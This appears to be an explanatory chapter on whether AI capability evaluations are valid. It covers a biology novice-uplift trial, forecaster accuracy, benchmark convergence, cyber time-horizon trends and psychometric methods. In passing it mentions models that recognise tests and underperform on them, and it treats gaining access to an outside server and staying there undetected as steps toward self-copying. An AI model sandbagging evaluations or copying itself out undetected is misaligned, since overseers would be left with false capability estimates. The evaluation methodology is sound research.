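*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Nobody taught either group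 how to do the work. Participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

The tasks were modelled on the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. The researchers' main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks:

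| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

There were only nine successes in total, too few to learn much from comparing the two final rates. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to pooled data from these three tasks and two others (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample). They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher in the group with language models. The language models probably helped a little, but the data are also compatible with no help.

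The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. On the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, and a novice can't easily spot such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense because people learn this kind of work largely by watching others do it.

### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median answers:

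| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. All three medians for the group with models were far too high, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are generally better at such questions.

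The virologists' forecasts look much better when judged on how much models would multiply the success rate. Their medians imply a multiplier of 40/30, or about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A ratio of two medians needn't match what any individual believed, and the interval includes both groups' figures. Still, the virologists seem to have misjudged the difficulty of laboratory work for a beginner more than the help a model provides. An analyst who scored these forecasters on success rates would give the virologists little weight, even if the risk model needed only the multiplier.

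The survey also shows that scoring forecasters against observed outcomes can make little difference to the estimate that matters. All the forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Parry and colleagues then picked out the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters and none were virologists. The group's median was 0.18%. That difference is small compared with the spread among all the forecasters, a quarter of whom said 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more.

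### Wrong in opposite directions

The trial result is especially surprising given how well models were doing on computer-based tests at the time. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments, and for each question the solver must pick out every correct statement from a list. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

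Zhang and colleagues gave novices this test and seven other sets of computer-based biology tasks. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI help scored 22.2%. Only ten people did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 others did the programming tasks.

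Participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models in one study can't explain why the multiplier was about 3.5 in one and about 1.4 in the other. The difference more likely comes from the tasks. A question about a failed experiment already contains an expert's description of what went wrong, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong. A result from one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks supports this explanation. When participants received the published paper that contained the key method, those with models did no better than those without (53% against 58%).

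In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but tests showed that o3 had already done it by April 2025. So experts underestimated how fast models would improve on the benchmark, but overestimated the practical effect measured in the trial. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two surveys had different questions and partly different respondents, but it rules out any simple correction such as always raising the experts' estimates.

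The two errors can also hide each other. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance that a model will match the virologists this year, and thinks such a model would raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. The expected rise is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points. If the model arrives and the true rise is 2 points, the forecast looks accurate. But if the panel forecasts again after the model is released, the 10% becomes 100% and the estimate rises to 15 points.

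When analysts ask experts about a capability proxy, the score is already known, so the experts can make only the second error, overestimating practical effects. The Cybench panel, for example, was told which puzzles the model could solve. If cybersecurity experts make the same mistake as the biologists, the panel's 40–65% for the strongest models is too high. One trial in another field is weak evidence that they do, but it does show which seed questions to choose. Questions about future benchmark scores won't reveal whether an expert overestimates practical effects, so at least half of the seed questions should be about measured results with real people.

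### A slowdown nobody forecast

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) provides another seed of this kind, from software engineering. In the trial, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists expected a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

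The forecasters agreed closely with one another, but they all got the direction wrong, and so did the people who had just done the work. An AI company that polls its own staff about how much a new model speeds them up should therefore expect some of the same error.

The result soon went out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools, in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks that they might have had to do unaided. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true speed-up may be larger. An expert who predicted a speed-up for early 2025 was wrong, but the prediction may have come true within a year. Because seed questions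 about AI go out of date quickly, an analyst should record which models each one refers to.

### Few successes, old models and a harmless virus

The Active Site result refutes the level of success the forecasters predicted, but not their prediction that models would roughly double novices' success. The group with models would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished. For the three core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' raw success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the forecasters' overall medians of 27% and 12%. The predicted level was too high because four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, and the median forecast in every group of forecasters was higher than that.

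Experts' optimism also reduced the trial's statistical power. Active Site chose its sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would succeed. At the success rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

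The study used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. People may also have learned to use them better. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. More practice might not have helped much, since the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

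The trial is itself a proxy for the real task. It was easier in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and used a virus that is simpler to make than influenza. It was harder in others, because participants had only 156 hours and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. Nobody knows which differences matter more. The participants were also beginners, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists, who could recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

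The forecasters treated the trial as relevant but limited evidence. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They said that if a repeat found a 25% success rate with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon, and their median forecast of the success rate with models was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The 5.2% figure they had just seen may have anchored these forecasts. Anyone who repeats the trial will be able to score the forecasts against the new result.

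## Checking whether independent evaluations agree

Experts can all make the same mistake, as the forecasters of the biology trial did, so analysts also compare a proxy with other tests of the same capability. But tests that share a format, a grader or a set of tools can agree because of what they share, even if none measures the target capability.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. For example, a model's score on a multiple-choice exam about hacking depends partly on its knowledge of hacking and partly on its skill at multiple-choice exams. If two tests agree because of their format or scoring, the agreement is a *method effect*. In an early example, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice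 quality. People who rate someone highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on others too, which probably explains more of the correlation than any real link between intelligence and voice.

An analyst who tests only one capability, or uses only one format, can't separate the two influences. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented one for 40 models that took an exam and a practical test in both hacking and laboratory biology:

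| | Hacking exam | Biology exam | Hacking practical | Biology practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exam | – | | | |
| Biology exam | 0.70 | – | | |
| Hacking practical | 0.55 | 0.50 | – | |
| Biology practical | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | – |

The analyst then makes three comparisons:

1. Tests of the same capability in different formats should correlate well above zero. They do, at 0.55.
2. That correlation should be higher than the one between tests that share neither capability nor format. It is, but only just (0.55 against 0.50).
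3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different capabilities in the same format. It isn't (0.55 against 0.70).

Every pair of tests in the table correlates at least 0.50, probably because newer and larger models do better at most things. Sharing a capability adds 0.05 to that, and sharing a format adds 0.20. As a result, a model's score on the biology exam predicts its score on the hacking exam better than its score on the practical hacking test does. An analyst who saw only the 0.55 correlation between the two hacking tests would miss this and report that they agree.

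Even the 0.05 difference may be due to chance. With 40 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.29 to 0.74, which is too wide to distinguish it confidently from 0.50.

Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement, for matrices with three or more traits, is that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. They also warn that an unreliable test correlates weakly with everything, which can make a method effect look larger than it is, and that a sample of very similar individuals lowers correlations. Good tests may therefore seem to disagree if an analyst compares only the five best models of the year.

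Few of the psychological tests examined did well when compared with an independent method. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78 with each other, but their ratings of each trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the test's measure of that trait, so they gave almost no support to the test.

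A test's validity is also in doubt if its scores correlate too strongly with scores on tests of other abilities. Three parts of a well-known test of social intelligence correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and on average slightly more with parts of a test of mental alertness, so the data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. Discriminant evidence is always incomplete, because an analyst can show that a hacking test differs from a biology test and still not know whether it differs from a test of general programming.

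### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted these comparisons to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety properties, such as refusing harmful requests. Few if any benchmarks have enough validity evidence to serve as a standard for the rest, so the researchers gave benchmarks the same label if their makers described similar aims. They then tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the median one and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

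They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* models have no tied scores and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models differ by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

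Two benchmarks can produce the same ranking for different reasons, so the researchers also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks. They assumed that a model of ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)). For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They tested both versions on the 20% of answers they had held back, measuring how often each version gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities predict the answers no better than a single one, the data give no reason to think the benchmarks measure different things.

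| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in accuracy from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Many of the safety benchmarks agreed poorly with each other. On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore make a model look good or bad on "bias" by choosing which bias benchmark to report.

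The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. A reasoning benchmark correlated about as well with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. Except for summarisation, the average correlation was the same to two decimal places whether or not benchmarks shared a label. Scores on benchmarks like these couldn't support an argument that a model has dangerous knowledge but can't reason well enough to use it.

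Refusal and over-refusal were easier to tell apart. A refusal benchmark tests whether a model declines harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark tests whether it answers harmless requests that sound harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Several of these benchmarks come in matching halves scored by the same judge. A method effect would have made the two scores more similar, but they still diverged.

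However, both kinds of benchmark may measure a single tendency to refuse, which would raise one score and lower the other. The item-level formula can't represent a trait that works in opposite directions, which may account for part of the 0.062. But OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, agreed much more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, so it measures something other than general ability.

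### A bias test that tracks reasoning

Desai and colleagues also checked whether individual benchmarks belong in the group they are labelled with. They compared the average strength of a benchmark's correlations with its own group and with a rival group. For BBQ, a test of social bias, correlations were on average 0.15 stronger with the reasoning group than with the bias group (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

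An example from the questions suggests why. Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly about missing information, and either error lowers the accuracy score by the same amount. A developer could therefore raise the score by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its bias. OpenAI reported only one bias result from the 56 benchmarks for GPT-5, the accuracy score, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

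An earlier statistical analysis had grouped BBQ with reasoning, so the researchers had reason to suspect it before they ran the test. This makes the result more convincing than if they had searched all 56 benchmarks for one that fitted badly.

### How much of the agreement comes from format

The bias benchmarks showed the clearest method effect. Some of them give separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, the correlations within a benchmark were higher by 0.72 on average.

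The researchers fitted a regression to the correlations between pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, with one term for a shared concept label and another for a shared format. The three formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that a language model judges. Sharing a format added 0.275 to the correlation, while sharing a concept label added 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the scoring, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept label disappeared.

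That last result is harder to interpret than it looks because a language model scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks in the data and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The regression therefore had little information to separate the effect of being scored by a language model from the effect of testing refusal. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests. This supports the researchers' explanation, but it is only one benchmark.

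They also rescored four benchmarks with a different judge, and the result barely changed. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on how one particular judge scores. But the new judge also scored all four benchmarks, so we can't tell from this test what would happen if each had its own judge.

Prompting can matter as much as scoring. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, a large benchmark study from 2022, on the 14 benchmarks the two shared. The average correlation was 0.74 for ten of these but 0.25 for the other four. HELM's prompts included some solved examples before each question, whereas Desai and colleagues gave only instructions. On one of the four benchmarks, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 questions needed two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

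The comparison covers only three models, and a rank correlation among three models without ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also chose the four benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, so a low correlation was inevitable. The results don't show how much prompting matters in general, but they do show that a test can end up measuring whether models follow a format, and that comparing two runs can reveal this.

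The broader findings are fairly robust. When Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released after, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth pointed the same way, but there were too few models to be sure. They acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may explain why reasoning and knowledge look alike. They also acknowledge that benchmark makers often describe their aims too vaguely for anyone to say which tests should agree. They left out every benchmark that takes more than one exchange with the model, so their data contain nothing like a practical hacking exercise. An analyst could fill that gap for a new proxy by running it on some of the same models and comparing the results with the data Desai and colleagues released.

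### Striking out agreement that a shared error could produce

Filling in a full matrix takes several tests and dozens of models. An analyst usually has two or three evaluations of one model, perhaps from different organisations, that reach the same conclusion. The analyst can still check how independent they are:

1. For each evaluation, list every error that could have produced the result even if the conclusion is wrong.
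2. Note whether each error makes the model look more capable or less capable.
3. Find the errors that could affect both evaluations and push them towards the conclusion they share. Strike out any agreement that such an error could produce.
4. Write down which errors the remaining agreement still rules out. If there are none, rerun one evaluation without the shared error or find a different kind of test.

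The direction of an error matters because the same flaw can undermine one conclusion and leave another intact. Weak tools, for example, lower a model's scores. They might fully explain why two evaluations agree that a model can't hack a server, but not why they would agree that it can.

**Leaked test items** make models look more capable, so two evaluations can agree because the items in both have leaked. Two hacking benchmarks, for example, might take their puzzles from the same public competitions, whose solutions are online. Even if the benchmarks share no puzzles, a model may have seen both sets in training. Their agreement still counts as evidence of hacking ability if the model also does well on puzzles written after its training ended and kept private.

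Weak prompting or tools usually make models look less capable. RAND researchers gave novices and technically skilled people eight hours to work on difficult hacking puzzles with the best chatbots of August 2025, and both groups failed to solve most of the harder ones. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people without security expertise can now solve all of the puzzles with AI agents, which run commands themselves. The models also improved in the meantime, so the tools don't account for the whole change. But two studies from 2025 that both relied on chatbots could easily have agreed that novices were harmless, and neither would have shown what novices could do with an agent.

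A model's safeguards can have the same effect as poor tools. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on tests with an answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Anyone who read its score as a measure of knowledge would have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge, and a second test of the model with the same safeguards might well have seemed to confirm that reading.

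A shared grader can make the scores from two evaluations both too high or both too low. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of tasks in each evaluation, and the grader wrongly accepts a fifth of the failures. Both evaluations will report a success rate of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%. The scores agree, but they are almost three times the true rate. People who grade a sample of answers by hand would quickly find the error.

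Models that behave differently when tested are the hardest problem, because the error may affect every evaluation at once. If a model can recognise certain tests and does worse on them than it would in real use, those tests will agree that it lacks the capability, and adding another of the same kind won't help. The analyst needs evidence from conditions that the model can't easily distinguish from real use, or has to say that the agreement doesn't rule this error out.

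Campbell and Fiske recommend using different sources of data, settings, observers and scoring procedures when the methods can't be fully independent. Having different organisations run the evaluations is a weaker safeguard, since two institutes may run the same public benchmark with the same software.

### Two similar doubling times

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of how fast AI is improving at two kinds of work. Both estimates use *time horizons*, meaning the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

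AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon on its own cyber tasks, from late 2024 to February 2026. For METR's software tasks it gives 4.2 months. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 5.9 and 7.2 a year. METR's figure is within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI's estimate takes when any one model is left out.

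In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, this comparison belongs with *different capabilities in the same format*, the cells that held 0.70 in the invented example. AISI describes software engineering as related to cyber but broader. The comparison is therefore not convergent evidence about hacking, even though the two institutes have different tasks and different human testers. If models were improving at all self-contained computer tasks, or if the time-horizon method favoured steady exponential growth, the two figures would be close whether or not either set of tasks measured the ability to attack real companies.

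The independence check makes it clearer what the agreement is worth:

| Possible error | Does it affect both? | Could it explain the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| One set of tasks happens to suit recent models | No, the tasks are different | No |
| Human times are all too short or too long | Possibly | No, a constant error doesn't change the doubling time |
| Human times are wrong mainly for long tasks | Possibly | Yes |
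| Tasks are self-contained, with clear goals | Yes | Yes |
| The fitted curve is the wrong shape | Yes, AISI fitted both | Yes |
| The newest models solve nearly all the long tasks | Yes, but only for the newest models | Not much, since both figures exclude Claude Mythos Preview |

The first row shows that AISI's result was not specific to its own puzzles, so someone planning for steady growth in this kind of task can be more confident. The fourth row is the main weakness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and little penalty for mistakes. AISI's hacking tasks are also self-contained, so both trends could be accurate and still overstate progress against a defended network.

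Errors in human completion times are another concern. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. METR's estimates are also uncertain for long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours at 50% reliability, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

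The closeness of 4.7 and 4.2 also depends on when AISI made the comparison. In November 2025, its estimate for its own tasks was 8 months. Soon after the February 2026 estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a faster trend, because its tasks were no longer hard enough. It had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) so that it could compare models over time. Without this limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

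The firm Lyptus Research produced a third estimate by applying METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or growth by a factor of about 4.3 each year. Because the Lyptus study and AISI's measure the same capability in the same way, their rough agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability, which they define as agreement between very similar methods.

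Two evaluations can find similar doubling times but different abilities, so agreement on the growth rate doesn't tell a developer what a model can do now. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about five months for hacking tasks, but much shorter horizons than METR had found for software. He thought part of the difference might come from his estimates of how long the tasks take humans, which he based largely on the fastest team's times in Cybench. If every human time in a set is a third of what it should be, every horizon will also be a third of its proper length, but the doubling time won't change.

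### The same capability in another format

The evidence lacks a comparison between AISI's puzzles and a different kind of hacking test. AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack, come closest. The early ranges had no defences. AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

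AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Results from the ranges and the puzzles therefore both indicate that models' hacking ability rose quickly during 2026, and planted flaws can't explain that agreement because Zero Energy had none.

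The evaluations still share some errors. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI also misconfigured its router, which let the models skip a step by pretending to connect from inside the network. That mistake makes the models' success on Zero Energy less impressive, but it affected only the range, so it can't explain why the puzzle results agree with the range results. The lack of a security team is a more serious problem for a claim about defended companies, because more tests of the same kind would have the same flaw.

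A very different method has produced a less dramatic trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, cites OpenAI's data on tasks from its own research. The length of task that OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This evidence is useful because researchers' daily work doesn't share the tidy format of a benchmark. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and staff may give a better model messier tasks, which would hide some of its improvement. The data also concern research, so they are weak evidence about whether AISI's figure for hacking is right.

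### Two readings of disagreement

When two tests of a capability disagree, one of them may be a bad measure, or the capability may have several parts and each test may measure a different one. Campbell and Fiske list both explanations and add a third, that neither test is a good measure.

Desai and colleagues don't blame the safety benchmarks for their weak agreement, because many safety concepts probably have several parts. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The signs don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. Two fairness benchmarks in their data define fairness differently. One penalises a model whose predictions differ between groups, while the other rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context calls for it, so they could rank models in opposite orders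 even if both tests were flawless.

When two tests disagree, an analyst should first rerun both, because noise alone can make good measures disagree, and then read the tasks and the models' answers. BBQ's questions, for example, show how poor reasoning could pass for bias, which suggests a bad measure. If the tasks look sound but cover different skills, the analyst can list the skills in each test, predict which tests should agree, and check those predictions on models that haven't taken either test.

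Evaluators need to make their predictions beforehand, because otherwise anyone can excuse an embarrassing result by saying that the tests measure different parts of the capability. A developer whose model passes one hacking test and fails another could say afterwards that the test it passed measures a harmless skill. Cronbach and Meehl's rule that investigators must state their predictions openly also applies here.

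If the capability does have several parts, averaging the scores can hide important differences between models. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time at getting access to an outside server and 10% of the time at staying there undetected. Another succeeds half the time at each. Both average 50%, but if the two steps are independent, the first model completes both 9% of the time and the second 25%. An analyst assessing a claim about self-copying should therefore report the two scores separately and, if possible, test the steps in sequence.

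## Applying test theory built for people to AI models

Psychologists use statistical methods to estimate how many abilities a set of tests measures. They give the tests to many people and look for the smallest number of abilities that would explain the correlations between scores on different tests. Applying these methods to AI models might show whether a hacking benchmark measures hacking or only general ability. But the methods rely on assumptions about test-takers that are roughly true of people and often false of models, and researchers applying them to models have reported anywhere from one ability to eight.

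### Two ways to get from scores to abilities

*Factor analysis* starts from the correlations between tests. The analyst treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities, called factors, plus a part that belongs to that test alone:

score on test *i* = *λ*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + *λ*ᵢ₂*f*₂ + … + *e*ᵢ

Here *f*₁ is a model's level on one factor, and *λ*ᵢ₁ is that factor's *loading*, its weight in test *i*. The last term, *e*ᵢ, covers noise and anything specific to that test.

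If there is only one factor and the scores are standardised, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose a hacking exam has a loading of 0.9 on general ability and a biology exam has a loading of 0.8. The correlation between the exams will then be 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, so general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in hacking scores. The other 19% comes from noise and skill specific to hacking. A factor on which all the tests load heavily is a *general factor*. The software calculates the loadings but doesn't name the factors, so the analyst has to name each one by looking at which tests load on it most.

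*Item response theory* deals with single questions. The formula that Desai and colleagues used for their 37 benchmarks included only a model's ability *θ* and a question's difficulty *b*. A fuller version has two more terms:

probability of a correct answer = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

The term *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. On a question with four options, *c* is 0.25. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, and a model two units above it does so 91% of the time. Once analysts have estimated these numbers for every question, they can put models that answered different questions on the same scale.

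Both methods need many test-takers, drawn independently from one population, and questions that work the same way for all of them.

### Models from the same family

A psychologist who tests 500 unrelated adults has close to 500 separate pieces of evidence. Models are much less independent. Many are retrained versions of the same parent model, and most learned from overlapping collections of web text. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, 17 of which came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. If one company trains all its models heavily on both mathematics and code, those two scores will rise together across its models. Factor analysis could then identify a "mathematics and code" ability that only reflects that company's choice of training data.

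In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and used clustering software to remove near-copies. They then dropped models that had similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which left 591. Looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave much the same results, so near-copies probably didn't drive the findings. But two models with quite different names can be derived from the same model, so filtering by name can miss related models.

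The formula for correlated judges can be used to estimate roughly how much precision is lost when models are related. Suppose an analyst has 96 models in 24 families of four, and the scores within a family correlate 0.8. Each family counts as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent models, so the whole sample is equivalent to about 28. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.50 would be 0.33 to 0.64 with 96 independent models, but widens to 0.16 to 0.74 with 28.

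It's also unclear what population the models represent. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. The population also changes quickly, so we can learn little about a typical model today from a typical model of two years ago. Human IQ scores drift slowly enough that a psychologist can compare this year's test-takers with those of ten years ago.

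### Questions that don't mean the same thing to every model

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic problem about cricket scores may lack it, because pupils who have never seen cricket may do worse than pupils who are equally good at arithmetic and know the game.

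Leaked questions break invariance for models. Two models of equal ability might each score 62.5% on a test of 100 questions that neither has seen. If one of them has memorised the answers to 40 questions on a similar test, it will score 60 × 0.625 + 40 = 77.5%, and the 15-point gap between the models will be due entirely to memorisation. Rewording questions can also cause problems. Kearns cites several studies in which models' scores shifted drastically when researchers paraphrased questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems.

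Analysts can check whether each question measures the same thing in two groups of models, such as those trained before and after the questions went online. They match models across the groups by their scores on unpublished questions. If the later models do much better than their matches on a question, that question isn't measuring the same thing in both groups, and analysts should drop it.

Tests designed for people raise the same problem more severely, because people and models differ more than any two groups of people. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) argues for comparing models directly with human ability and tracking their progress as psychologists do with normed tests. A norm turns a raw score into a position among people. An IQ of 130, for instance, means someone did better than about 98% of the population. A person's position on one test helps predict many of their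 other abilities, because scores on different ability tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, but the same correlations may not hold for a model.

In research reported by PsyPost, commercial and open-source models took traditional IQ tests, and their performance varied widely with question format. If a model gets an IQ of 125 in one format and 85 in another, neither score measures its intelligence relative to people. Psychologists use reasoning tests to see how people handle unfamiliar problems, but a model may have read thousands of similar puzzles in training. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether models' scores reflect intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what they have learned.

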